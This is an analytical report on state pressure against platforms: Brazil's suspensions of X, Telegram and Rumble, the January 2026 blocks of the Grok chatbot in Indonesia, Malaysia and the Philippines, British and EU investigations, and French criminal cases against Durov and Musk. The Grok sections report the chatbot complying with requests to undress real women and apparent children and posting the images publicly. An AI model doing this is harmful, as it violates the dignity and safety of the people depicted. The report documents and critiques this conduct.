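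The bans were also broad. Moraes ordered whole accounts blocked, which prevents a person's future lawful posts as well as unlawful ones. The Marco Civil requires removal orders to clearly identify the specific content at issue. One of the nine accounts X finally blocked belonged to a sitting senator, Marcos do Val. The panel answered that freedom of expression does not protect people who use their profiles to commit crimes, and that blocking the profiles was necessary to stop them. This is plausible for someone who reposts the same threat every time a platform deletes it, but less convincing as a general rule, because a court could usually start by ordering the removal of specific posts.

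The treatment of Starlink drew a different complaint, because Starlink had not disobeyed the orders to block accounts and its parent, SpaceX, had shareholders who held no stake in X at the time. Moraes reasoned that the companies formed a "de facto economic group" because Musk directed them all towards the same ends. He cited Brazil's labour code and civil and tax cases for the principle that one member of a group can be liable for another's debts. He also cited a rule in the Civil Code that lets judges disregard a company's separate identity when its owners abuse it.

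Musk clearly controlled both companies, but it is questionable whether they pursued common ends, since selling satellite internet in the Amazon has little to do with running a social network. The European Commission considered a similarly wide definition of X's provider in 2024, but its final decision left SpaceX out. Moraes's approach was effective because it reached assets that X's own conduct had not put at risk, which also made it unfair to SpaceX's other investors.

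The fine on VPN users was the court's least defensible measure. The Novo party asked the court to strike down the suspension, or at least this fine, according to STF (2024). Moraes replied that the fine applied only to people who tried to evade the order through technological subterfuge (Azedo (2024), in *Turma do Supremo endossa medidas contra Musk*). That barely narrows the fine, because opening X through a VPN was the subterfuge he had in mind. If half of the 82,000 accounts still posting about politics each day had belonged to VPN users in Brazil, they would have owed about R$2 billion a day. The court cannot have expected to collect that, so the fine worked mainly as a deterrent, and the people most careful to obey the law gave up the most.

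Critics also dispute whether the law allowed a suspension. Moraes relied on Article 12 of the Marco Civil, which lists suspension among the penalties for breaking the law's rules on personal data and communications records, but X's offence was ignoring account bans and refusing to name a representative. He also relied on the Civil Code, which requires a foreign company authorised to operate in Brazil to keep a representative there with power to settle disputes and receive court papers. The Code is a sound basis for demanding a representative, but it is less clear that it permits a judge to cut off 22 million people when a company doesn't provide one.

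The suspension covered most of the campaign for the municipal elections of 6 October, and Novo alleged that Moraes wanted to silence his political opponents. Moraes had cited the elections as a reason for urgency because he expected extremist groups to exploit X before the vote. Another justice on the panel accepted that the suspension was grave but considered it necessary after X had ignored all milder measures (STF, 2024). Moraes had tried fines first, but not an intermediate step such as barring Brazilian companies from advertising on X, which would have cost it money without cutting off its users.

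### Telegram in 2022 and Rumble since 2025

Moraes had earlier used the same threat against Telegram. In March 2022 he ordered its suspension after it ignored several of his orders, including some to block accounts run by Allan dos Santos, a pro-Bolsonaro blogger living in the United States. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, apologised and said the company had missed the court's emails. Telegram appointed a representative and carried out the outstanding orders, and Moraes withdrew the suspension within days.

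Telegram had no equivalent of Starlink for the court to seize, so the threat to its Brazilian market seems to have been enough to make Durov concede. He also had not made refusal a public cause, as Musk later would, and he could blame an overlooked inbox. Even after his concession, a lower federal court suspended Telegram for a few days in April 2023 because it had not handed over all the data police wanted about neo-Nazi groups.

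Rumble has responded very differently. In February 2025 Moraes ordered it to block accounts linked to dos Santos and to name a representative within 48 hours. Rumble did neither, and he suspended it until it met the same three conditions he had set for X, according to International IDEA's *February 2025* (2025). The company denounced this as censorship, and its US lawsuit against Moraes was still pending in July 2026.

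Rumble became accessible again in parts of Brazil on 5 February 2026, after obtaining new internet addresses through another company, much as X had done with Cloudflare. The court said the ban remained in force, and Anatel began blocking the new addresses (Particle.news' *Brazil Moves to Reblock Rumble After Unauthorized Return*). The Star's *Brazil seeks to restore block of Rumble video app* (2026) reports that this work was still under way on 9 February. Rumble does not appear to have met the conditions since then, and by early December 2026 the suspension had lasted more than 21 months.

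A suspension therefore does not reliably produce compliance, even when it lasts far longer than X's did. Rumble had much less to lose than X. It had already withdrawn from Brazil at the end of 2023 rather than obey court orders, and had returned only shortly before Moraes suspended it. Its owners also have no large Brazilian business that he could hold liable. Because Rumble differs from X in both respects, it is unclear from comparing them which difference mattered more, but Telegram backed down quickly, which suggests that the value of the market can be enough to make a platform comply.

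Rumble's refusal matters less to an authority that mainly wants to keep content away from its residents, because most Brazilians cannot easily reach the videos whether the company cooperates or not. But they also lose access to everything lawful on the site for as long as the company refuses to comply.

### Platform liability after the 2025 ruling

When Moraes suspended X, Article 19 of the Marco Civil made a platform liable for a user's post only if it had ignored a specific court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that this rule was partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for much illegal content if they leave it up after a complaint, even without a court order, and they have a duty of care to act against the most serious kinds. The old rule still applies to defamation. In May 2026 the government issued two decrees on how the new system works, and in June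 the court clarified its ruling, according to *Intermediary Liability in Brazil* (2026), an analysis by EFF, an American digital rights group.

The change gives platforms a reason to remove posts before a judge gets involved, which could mean fewer confrontations like the one in 2024. It may also lead them to remove too much, as EFF warns, because a platform risks damages for leaving a post up and usually risks little by deleting it. *Decisão do STF sobre Marco Civil da Internet gera onda de bloqueios* (Vilela, 2026) attributes a rise in automatic blocking by Meta to the ruling. Meta could have had other reasons, such as the general election that month, but one would expect the ruling to increase blocking.

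This kind of liability will probably affect Meta much more than Rumble, because someone who wins damages still has to collect them. The court tried to address this by requiring platforms that operate in Brazil to keep an office and a representative there, so the demand that X resisted in 2024 now applies to all of them.

X has met it so far. Its Brazilian subsidiary has an address in São Paulo, and in August 2026 it filed a compliance plan with the electoral court for that year's general election. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) says that X processes orders from Brazilian authorities and can restrict posts that break local law even if they follow X's own rules. It also lists politically motivated government requests among twelve risks to the election, and rates the remaining risk as negligible. This is a change of tone for a company whose owner had called Moraes a dictator two years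 earlier.

The subsidiary also says that it cannot technically or legally intervene in how X or its chatbot Grok works, because only the foreign companies that run them can. A local representative can receive an order and pay a fine, but the court still depends on people abroad to change the service.

Brazilian officials still threaten suspension when that cooperation fails. In August 2026 the first lady, Rosângela da Silva, and the federal government's legal office suggested blocking Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Desideri (2026) argues in *Bloqueio do Discord sugerido por Janja e AGU supera rigor do STF* that a block would go beyond even the Supreme Court's strict approach to platform liability.

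## Short blocks on an AI product: Grok in January 2026

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, because people were using it to undress others in photographs. The blocks were narrower than Brazil's, which covered all of X, and lasted between five and 22 days. X and Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the chatbot twice that month. The first restriction came before any country had blocked Grok, and so many governments were pressing at the time of the second that it is hard to say how much the blocks contributed to it.

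### What users did with Grok, and how often

Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

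The three New York Times reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images to estimate how many were sexual. One model picked out images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and used an AI tool to help classify them. The tool found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. The Center also counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated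 an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The Center's best-known figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is scaled up from 101 images in the sample that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and that range does not account for mistakes in judging people's ages.

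The 23,000 figure is also not a count of illegal images. The Center did not look at users' prompts, so it could not tell altered photographs of real people from images of people Grok had invented. Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and it is based on how old people looked rather than on a legal finding. Australia's eSafety reviewed some early reports for possible child exploitation and found that none had so far met the legal threshold. But eSafety had seen only a few cases, and if even one in ten of the 23,000 images were illegal, Grok would have published more than 2,000 illegal images in under two weeks.

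X was also slow to remove images. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible, and anyone with an image's URL could still open it after X had removed the post.

### Which pressure came before which change

*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records what governments did until mid-January. *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026) gives the dates of Malaysia's correspondence with the company.

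| Date | What governments did | What X and xAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 January | India and Malaysia sent X formal notices | |
| 5 January | Ofcom demanded an explanation by 9 January | |
| 7 January | | X answered Malaysia |
| 8 January | Malaysia sent a second notice; the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok | X limited Grok's image-making on X to paying users (some reports say 9 January) |
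| 9 January | Three US senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their app store rules | X answered Ofcom and Malaysia's second notice |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocked Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | X stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes, and announced geoblocks on generating such images |
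| 16 January | The Philippines blocked Grok | |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifted its block | X told Malaysian officials that its safeguards were in place |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifted its block | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia announced that it was restoring access | X had by then sent Indonesia written commitments |

X first responded by warning users who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Its replies to Malaysia also relied on users, in this case to report bad images. The Malaysian regulator, MCMC, objected that the risk came from the tool's design. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, sided with X, saying responsibility lay with users. Malaysia had the better case. Users did choose to make the requests, but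 Grok could have refused them before any image existed, whereas users can report an image only after they have seen it.

Restricting the feature to paying users substantially reduced the number of images. Engadget's complaint that this turned the problem into a premium feature is still fair, since anyone willing to pay could keep making them. X had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone. On 6 January its head of product had boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

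No country had blocked Grok when X made this change, so a block cannot have caused it, although X may have feared one. Ofcom's demand is a more likely cause, because its deadline was 9 January. Britain's then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had also just promised Ofcom his "full support to take action". But India and Malaysia were also waiting for better answers, and X may simply have wanted to stop paying to generate half a million free images a day.

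X's second change went further by stopping Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for all users worldwide, including paying ones. But X and xAI would geoblock the generation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such images are illegal, according to a Futurism timeline. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* draws the same distinction.

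By 14 January, Grok had been offline in Indonesia for four days and in Malaysia for three, and Ofcom's investigation was two days old. Andrews points out in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that X announced its changes shortly after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began his investigation. This timing is weak evidence that Bonta caused the changes, because X had to decide on new rules, build them into Grok and work out where they applied, and it probably started before 14 January.

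The worldwide scope of the change is a better clue to why X made it. X usually responds to a country's demand by geoblocking only in that country. If it had been worried only about the Southeast Asian blocks, it could have switched off photo editing only in Indonesia and Malaysia. A worldwide ban makes more sense as a response to many governments at once, or to legal trouble in the United States, where X cannot avoid a court by withdrawing.

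X also had less political support at home than in its other disputes. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the images unacceptable and a clear violation of the Take It Down Act, which he had sponsored, though he also said he was encouraged by X's response. The three senators who wrote to Apple and Google were Democrats. If the two companies had removed X and Grok from their app stores, Musk would have lost new users everywhere, which would have hurt him far more than losing Grok in Indonesia. Neither had removed the apps by 22 January, and it is unclear whether X took the possibility seriously.

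The blocks may therefore have contributed to the second change, but they were probably not enough to cause it on their own. The Philippines blocked Grok after X had made both changes, so its block caused neither.

### How three governments could act within days

Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice. In the Philippines, the telecoms regulator cut off access nationwide within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). To block Grok, Ofcom would have needed to gather evidence and persuade a court.

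Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary for a research institute in Singapore, attributes the speed of the blocks to experience. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had all blocked websites before over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and the working arrangements with network operators. Trajano argues against explaining the speed by religion. Indonesia and Malaysia are mostly Muslim and the Philippines is mostly Catholic, but other conservative societies had seen similar images and not acted as aggressively. Experience explains how the three governments could act so fast better than it explains why they wanted to, since other governments also have such powers and did not use them against Grok. Trajano suggests that political incentives and concern for international reputation motivated them.

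Malaysia's communications minister told Bernama (2026) that the restriction applied only to Grok and not to the rest of X. This spared people who used X for news or conversation, and it avoided the strongest objection to Brazil's suspension, that it silenced a great deal of lawful speech. But Musk also had less to lose, because Grok's users in one country were worth far less to him than X's 22 million users in Brazil.

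A block on Grok alone also has a technical weakness. Operators can block Grok's website and the addresses its app uses, but they cannot block only Grok's account on X, because its posts reach users through the same encrypted connection as everyone else's. Without X's help, the blocks would have worked better against the separate Grok app than against the public images on X that had caused the outcry.

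### What the company promised

| Country | Grok blocked | Length | What the company promised or confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 10 January to 1 February | 22 days | A letter promising stronger safeguards, limits on some features, stricter policies and a procedure for incidents |
| Malaysia | 11 to 23 January | 12 days | Confirmation at a meeting that the required measures were in place |
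| Philippines | 16 to 21 January | 5 days | A pledge to disable image manipulation that could produce deepfakes, and to exclude pornography |

X's letter to Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, listed only general measures against misuse, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. X would strengthen technical safeguards, restrict access to certain features, tighten its internal policies and their enforcement, and activate protocols for responding to incidents. ANTARA's summary includes no targets or deadlines, whereas the commitments on review times that Ofcom obtained from X in May did. Indonesia would therefore find it hard to prove that X had broken its word.

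ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that Indonesia had already restored access. But the ministry's own statement of 1 February, which is better evidence, described the restoration as just beginning.

Malaysia appears to have lifted its block without getting a letter from X. Officials met X's representatives on 21 January, and X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place. The regulator restored access two days later based on these "initial confirmations", according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026), and said it would keep monitoring Grok. X had announced its worldwide restrictions a week before the meeting, so it may have been describing changes it had already made. Malaysia had also said on 13 January that it would take legal action against X and xAI.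 Its decision to restore access only ten days later suggests that it mainly wanted the feature changed.

xAI made its most specific promise to the Philippines, agreeing to remove features that could be used to make deepfakes and to exclude all pornographic material. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) reports that the changes were for the Philippine market. If xAI fully kept this promise, Filipino users had a more restricted Grok than people in most other countries, where the separate app still produced sexual content. A Philippine official said that the authorities had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied, but the check must have been quick, because the episode lasted only five days.

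These promises would be of little use to a regulator that had to enforce them in court. The three governments had less need for precise terms because they could block Grok again almost immediately. Indonesia said it would test the measures and suspend access if it found "inconsistencies or further violations", according to Republic World's *Indonesia Lets Elon Musk's Grok Back Online Under Tight Supervision* (2026). But a government that can block a service in a day without a judge can also do so for bad reasons, and vague terms give the company little to cite in its defence.

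### What Grok still did after the restrictions

In the week after 14 January, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had apparently been better at restricting particular kinds of clothing than at stopping people from making sexualised pictures of women without their consent.

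Users could also switch to Grok's own app and website, which the new limits did not cover and where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget reported that the app was still undressing real people after X had restricted the feature. Moving this activity off X reduces harm, because strangers no longer see each picture as soon as Grok makes it. But someone can save a private image and send it to the victim's colleagues, and neither X nor the victim may know where it came from.

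The move also made the problem harder to measure. Researchers could estimate the number of sexualised images in January only because Grok had posted them publicly. Nobody outside xAI can randomly sample what people make in a private app, so a fall in public images is weak evidence that the total has fallen.

Outsiders also had trouble studying X itself. Oliver Marsh, head of technical research at the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, says that X blocked the group's work on sexual images made without consent. In *Sexualized images on X*, he adds that the problem goes well beyond Grok, since users also advertise undressing tools on the platform. The data access that X must provide by January 2027 would help such researchers.

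In February, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit in which its researchers would use accounts and devices under its control to test how X and Grok behaved, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom planned to finish the audit by the end of March, but its October update on the case included no results from it.

### The British investigation and the gap around chatbots

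Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that Ofcom's investigation of X "must not take months and months". Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in early December, after almost eleven months, and that Ofcom had not yet issued even a provisional notice.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the duties to protect children from legal but harmful content, without making a finding, after X closed a gap in its age checks for pornography. That fix is the only change to X that Ofcom has attributed to the investigation, and it had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. However, Ofcom's demands in early January may have influenced the restrictions X introduced that month.

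Ofcom could in principle have asked a court to block X, and it warned of this when it opened the case. In February it said that the law set a high bar for such an application, and that it was unlikely to make one routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. It would also have had to prove a continuing breach, which X's restrictions had made harder. Griffiths concedes that the process would not be particularly fast even with the changes he has proposed.

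A more basic difficulty is that Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers chatbots only in part. It regulates services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
- it does not search several websites or databases to answer them
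- it cannot generate pornography

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. If someone asks Grok's account on X to undress a colleague in a photo, and Grok posts the result where other users can see it, X has duties to limit the risk of such images and to take them down quickly. Those duties do not apply if the same person makes the same picture in the separate Grok app and nobody else on the service can see it. If the picture is pornographic, xAI has to keep children from accessing it, but the Act does not require xAI to stop an adult from making it.

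For this reason Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, though it was considering a narrower case against xAI over age checks. From 6 February 2026 it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created. A user who asked Grok for such an image could therefore be prosecuted, but Ofcom had no power to act against xAI for generating it.

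Data protection law filled part of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully, and whether they built in suitable safeguards. In mid-January, Canada's privacy commissioner had widened an existing investigation of X to include xAI. Both regulators can look at the private app as well as the public account, because someone's photograph is personal data wherever Grok alters it.

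### The Commission's case and X's missing risk assessment

The European Commission first acted to preserve evidence, ordering X on 8 January to keep internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the DSA, separate from the case that led to the €120 million fine. It also widened its older investigation of how X recommends posts to users.

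According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to users' physical and mental health. It is also investigating whether X carried out a special risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before releasing Grok features that would greatly change the platform's risks. The DSA requires very large platforms to do this in addition to their yearly assessment.

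Vergnolle examined the three yearly risk reports X has published for a forthcoming study and found that X did not mention or assess Grok in any of them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how X called child sexual abuse material in general a "highly adversarial area" but judged its controls adequate and classed the spread of such material as a low risk. It also cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

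X's best defence might be that Grok is a separate product that reports on X need not cover. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between the two and found that the company offers Grok in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it in both cases. That seems right for the account that posted the images, since it operated on X, replied to X's users and published to X's audience. Her conclusion is less obviously right for someone using Grok's own website without an X account. The Commission's December 2025 decision may help it here, because that decision already treated xAI's parent company as part of X's provider.

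The missing assessments make the Commission's case look strong. The Commission can ask to see what X had written about Grok's risks before the scandal, and if X had written nothing, X will struggle to argue that it assessed those risks diligently. The Commission does not have to prove that X intended anyone to make these images, or show exactly how many were illegal. But Vergnolle still described the outcome as open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission began its case.

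The Southeast Asian blocks were much faster than this, but they dealt with a single feature after it had caused harm. A Commission decision could require X to assess new AI features before release, and could stop other platforms from leaving a chatbot out of their reports. But if the Commission cannot enforce the law when the material involves children and is most clearly illegal, Vergnolle sees little hope for cases about disinformation or addictive design.

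The EU has meanwhile banned AI tools for undressing people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment that came into force in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. Her criticism is persuasive for images on X, where the DSA already applied, but weaker for the separate Grok app, because the Commission's DSA case covers only Grok's features inside X. A ban on the tool itself could apply even when a user never posts the picture. The effect of such a ban will depend largely on how authorities treat a general chatbot, since undressing people in images is one of its thousands of abilities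 and users can often get it to do this by slightly rewording a request.

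## Criminal liability for owners, executives and local staff

Fines and blocks take money or users from a company, but a criminal charge can put a person in prison. French prosecutors have pursued two platform owners. Police arrested Pavel Durov, who owns Telegram, near Paris in August 2024, and 30 days later he announced that the app would give police more of its users' data. Elon Musk, who owns X, ignored a summons from the same prosecutors in April 2026 and has so far faced few consequences. In India, employees face the threat of criminal charges, and X obeys orders there that it says are wrong.

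### Durov's arrest and the charges

Police detained Durov on 24 August 2024 as he got off his plane at Le Bourget airport. He spent four days in custody before investigating judges placed him under formal investigation, which is roughly a preliminary charge. According to DW's *France hands Telegram CEO Pavel Durov preliminary charges*, this step does not imply guilt and may not lead to a trial. The judges set bail at €5 million, told him to report to a police station twice a week and barred him from leaving France.

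A privacy website, I Am Not The Product (2026), counts twelve charges against Durov. Several accuse him of complicity in what Telegram's users did, such as distributing child sexual abuse material and dealing drugs. Prosecutors also accused Telegram of not cooperating with criminal investigations. 404 Media reports that Durov was arrested partly because Telegram was unwilling to provide user data in a child abuse case.

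The main charge comes from a January 2023 law known as LOPMI. It applies to people who run an online platform and knowingly let others use it to trade in plainly illegal goods, content or services. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison and a €500,000 fine when an organised group is involved. Reuters' *France uses tough, untested cybercrime law to target Telegram's Durov* (2024) said the law had no international equivalent and that prosecutors had yet to win a conviction under it.

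Because the law requires knowledge, investigators pressed Durov on what he had been told. eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations* gives extracts from his questioning in December 2024. Investigators cited press coverage of crime on Telegram and 400 reports that NCMEC, an American child protection organisation, said it had sent the company in 2023. Durov replied that there was "never anything solid" in the newspapers and that some French services had written to the wrong email addresses.

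The email defence could matter, since a company cannot knowingly ignore a request it never received. It is a weaker response to the reports from NCMEC, because Durov acknowledged that Telegram was in contact with the organisation and had an agreement with it.

The judges have since relaxed the conditions on Durov. From July 2025 he could spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates, where Telegram has its headquarters. In November 2025 they lifted the travel ban and the duty to report to police, and a judicial source said he had "fully complied" with his supervision, according to AFP's *France lifts travel ban on Telegram founder Durov* (2025).

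In July 2026 the judges questioned Durov for a fourth time, for more than six hours. His lawyers said they had complained to French and European courts and that prosecutors had produced no evidence against him in two years, according to *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов на допросе в парижском суде*, a report by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. Nothing reported by early December suggests that the judges have sent the case to trial.

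### What Telegram changed after the arrest

Telegram's published policy was to disclose a user's IP address and phone number only if a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. Telegram said in the policy that this had never happened, according to a legal commentary by Dufourq (2024). On 23 September 2024, Durov announced that Telegram would disclose the same data in response to any valid legal request (Fortune, 2024).

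Telegram's own figures, reported by AFP (2025), show that it answered four French requests in the first quarter of 2024, six in the second, 210 in the third and 673 in the fourth. Pavel Durov's arrest came about halfway through the third quarter.

| Country | Requests answered, January to September 2024 | Requests answered, October to December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | 220 | 673 |
| United States | 14 | 886 |
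| India | 6,992 | 7,649 |

The American figures come from 404 Media and the Indian ones from Gizmodo's *After Founder’s Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users*; both sets were derived partly by subtraction. Gizmodo also found that more than 98% of the British requests Telegram answered in 2024 came in the last quarter. The change lasted into 2025. Shelton, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that Telegram disclosed data on 22,777 users worldwide in the first quarter, compared with 5,826 a year earlier.

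These counts leave out the requests Telegram refused or ignored, so they do not show what share it complied with. Police forces probably sent more requests once they heard that Telegram was answering. If Durov is right about the email addresses, part of the French increase came from investigators finding the correct one. But a change of policy better explains the simultaneous jumps in Britain and the United States.

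Telegram was answering thousands of Indian requests for user data each quarter before Durov's arrest, so its claim never to have disclosed any was out of date. It also answered 203 Brazilian requests in the first nine months of 2024, according to figures from Durov that 404 Media published. Brazilian courts had already suspended Telegram once and threatened to do so another time. Durov said that Telegram had identified more than 10,000 users to authorities in the first half of 2024, but only 54 of them in response to French requests. Telegram evidently had the staff and systems to comply, but before the arrest it used them mostly for countries that had other ways to put pressure on it or a very large number of its users.

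The evidence on moderation is weaker. Telegram switched off People Nearby, a feature that showed users strangers close to them and that investigators suspected drug dealers and pimps of using. It also publishes how much child sexual abuse material it blocks after reports from four child protection organisations. Telegram gives the following totals:

| Period | Items blocked after reports |
| --- | --- |
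| January to June 2024 | 11,313 |
| July to December 2024 | 32,874 |
| January to June 2025 | 12,675 |
| July to December 2025 | 16,965 |

More than half of the peak in late 2024 came from a single batch of 17,554 reports, which the Dutch organisation Offlimits sent within about five weeks. In 2025 Telegram blocked about 31% more than it would have at the pace of early 2024. This improvement is much smaller than the one in data requests, and it depends on how many reports the organisations chose to send. It is also weak evidence of how much abuse material remains on the app.

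French officials seem satisfied with Telegram's cooperation. Sources working on organised crime cases told AFP that it had improved since Durov's arrest, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025).

### The investigation of X and Musk

The French case against X began on 12 January 2025, when prosecutors received two reports alleging that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. One came from a member of parliament and the other from a senior public official. Six months later the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) gave the investigation to the gendarmerie, a national police force. The office named two main offences, both committed as an organised group: tampering with an automated data system and fraudulently extracting data from one.

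The case grew after Grok posted Holocaust denial in French and, in January 2026, sexual images of real people. On 3 February 2026 gendarmes searched X's Paris office in the presence of officers from Europol, the EU's police agency. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) said it had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. It considered Yaccarino the company's legal manager at the time of the events and Musk its de facto manager. It also called X employees as witnesses. The office described its approach as "constructive" and said the interviews would let Musk and Yaccarino explain how they planned to comply with French law.

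Neither came. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reports that Musk had already called the investigation politically motivated and that X had called the search "abusive". The US Justice Department had also refused to help the French investigators.

On 6 May prosecutors asked investigating judges to take over. The list of suspected offences now had nine headings, including complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, publishing sexual deepfakes, and denying crimes against humanity. New headings covered the unlawful collection of personal data, poor data security and breaches of the secrecy of private messages. In the same announcement, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) said it wanted the judges to charge Musk, Yaccarino and three companies: X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings.

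One of the suspected offences in the X case is the LOPMI offence that Durov also faces, so the two cases overlap more than their publicity suggests. But prosecutors have given few details of how they think X helped people to trade illegally.

French prosecutors have been bolder about Musk's motives. In March they told American authorities that X might have orchestrated the Grok scandal to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock market listing, according to Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*. X did benefit from the attention, as its head of product boasted in January, but that is weak evidence that anyone planned the scandal. Unless prosecutors have better evidence than they have published, the allegation has probably helped Musk to portray the case as political.

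A book published in September 2026 by Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who led both investigations, may have done the same. She uses it to call for judges to charge Musk, according to Noude (2026) in *Elon Musk*. Her office had already formally asked for this in May, but a suspect can fairly object to a prosecutor making that case in a book before the judges have decided. Nothing reported by early December suggests that the judges have charged Musk or issued a warrant for him.

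### What French judges can do about someone who stays away

Musk broke a legal duty by missing the April interview, but prosecutors could not force him to attend. Jabkhiro and Patton (2026) explain in *Elon Musk does not appear at hearing in French prosecutors’ X probe* that prosecutors may decide to take a person who fails to appear into custody. Police would have to find Musk in France to do that.

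Investigating judges have more options. They can summon Musk to charge him. If he stays away again, they can issue a warrant that itself counts as placing him under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). His absence would not stop the case. French courts can also try and convict defendants in their absence, although those convicted this way can often demand a new trial once caught.

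Judges can turn a French warrant into a European arrest warrant, which police in every other EU country must in principle act on. For serious offences on a fixed list, which includes the sexual exploitation of children and computer crime, the arresting country does not check whether the conduct is a crime under its own law. If they did so for Musk, he could no longer visit his company Tesla's large factory outside Berlin without risking arrest. This would be a serious restriction for most people, but it might be mainly an inconvenience for Musk, who already runs the factory from Texas for most of the year.

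France would need the United States to extradite him, which is very unlikely because the US government will not even help France gather evidence.

The companies cannot avoid a trial by staying out of France, but a trial is less of a threat to them. French law lets a court fine a company up to five times the maximum for a person. For the LOPMI offence, that comes to €2.5 million, about a fiftieth of what X has already paid the European Commission.

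### Why Telegram changed and X did not

The simplest explanation is that France had Durov in custody, but not Musk. Telegram had long ignored French investigators, but it changed its policy within a month of the arrest. Durov told the judges that it was in custody that he "realised the seriousness of all the allegations".

But Durov has also complied with a court without being in its country. He gave in to Brazil's Supreme Court in 2022 because Telegram stood to lose the Brazilian market.

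Durov's French citizenship probably mattered less to his arrest than it first appears. French courts can also try foreigners for crimes committed in France, and police at Le Bourget could have arrested an American just as easily. His citizenship may, however, have given him more reason to visit.

Support from an owner's home government is harder to dismiss as a factor. Durov is also a citizen of the Emirates and Russia. After his arrest, the Emirates made a routine request for consular access to him. Washington has openly backed Musk, which makes it safer for him to ignore a summons and would give France more to lose by detaining him.

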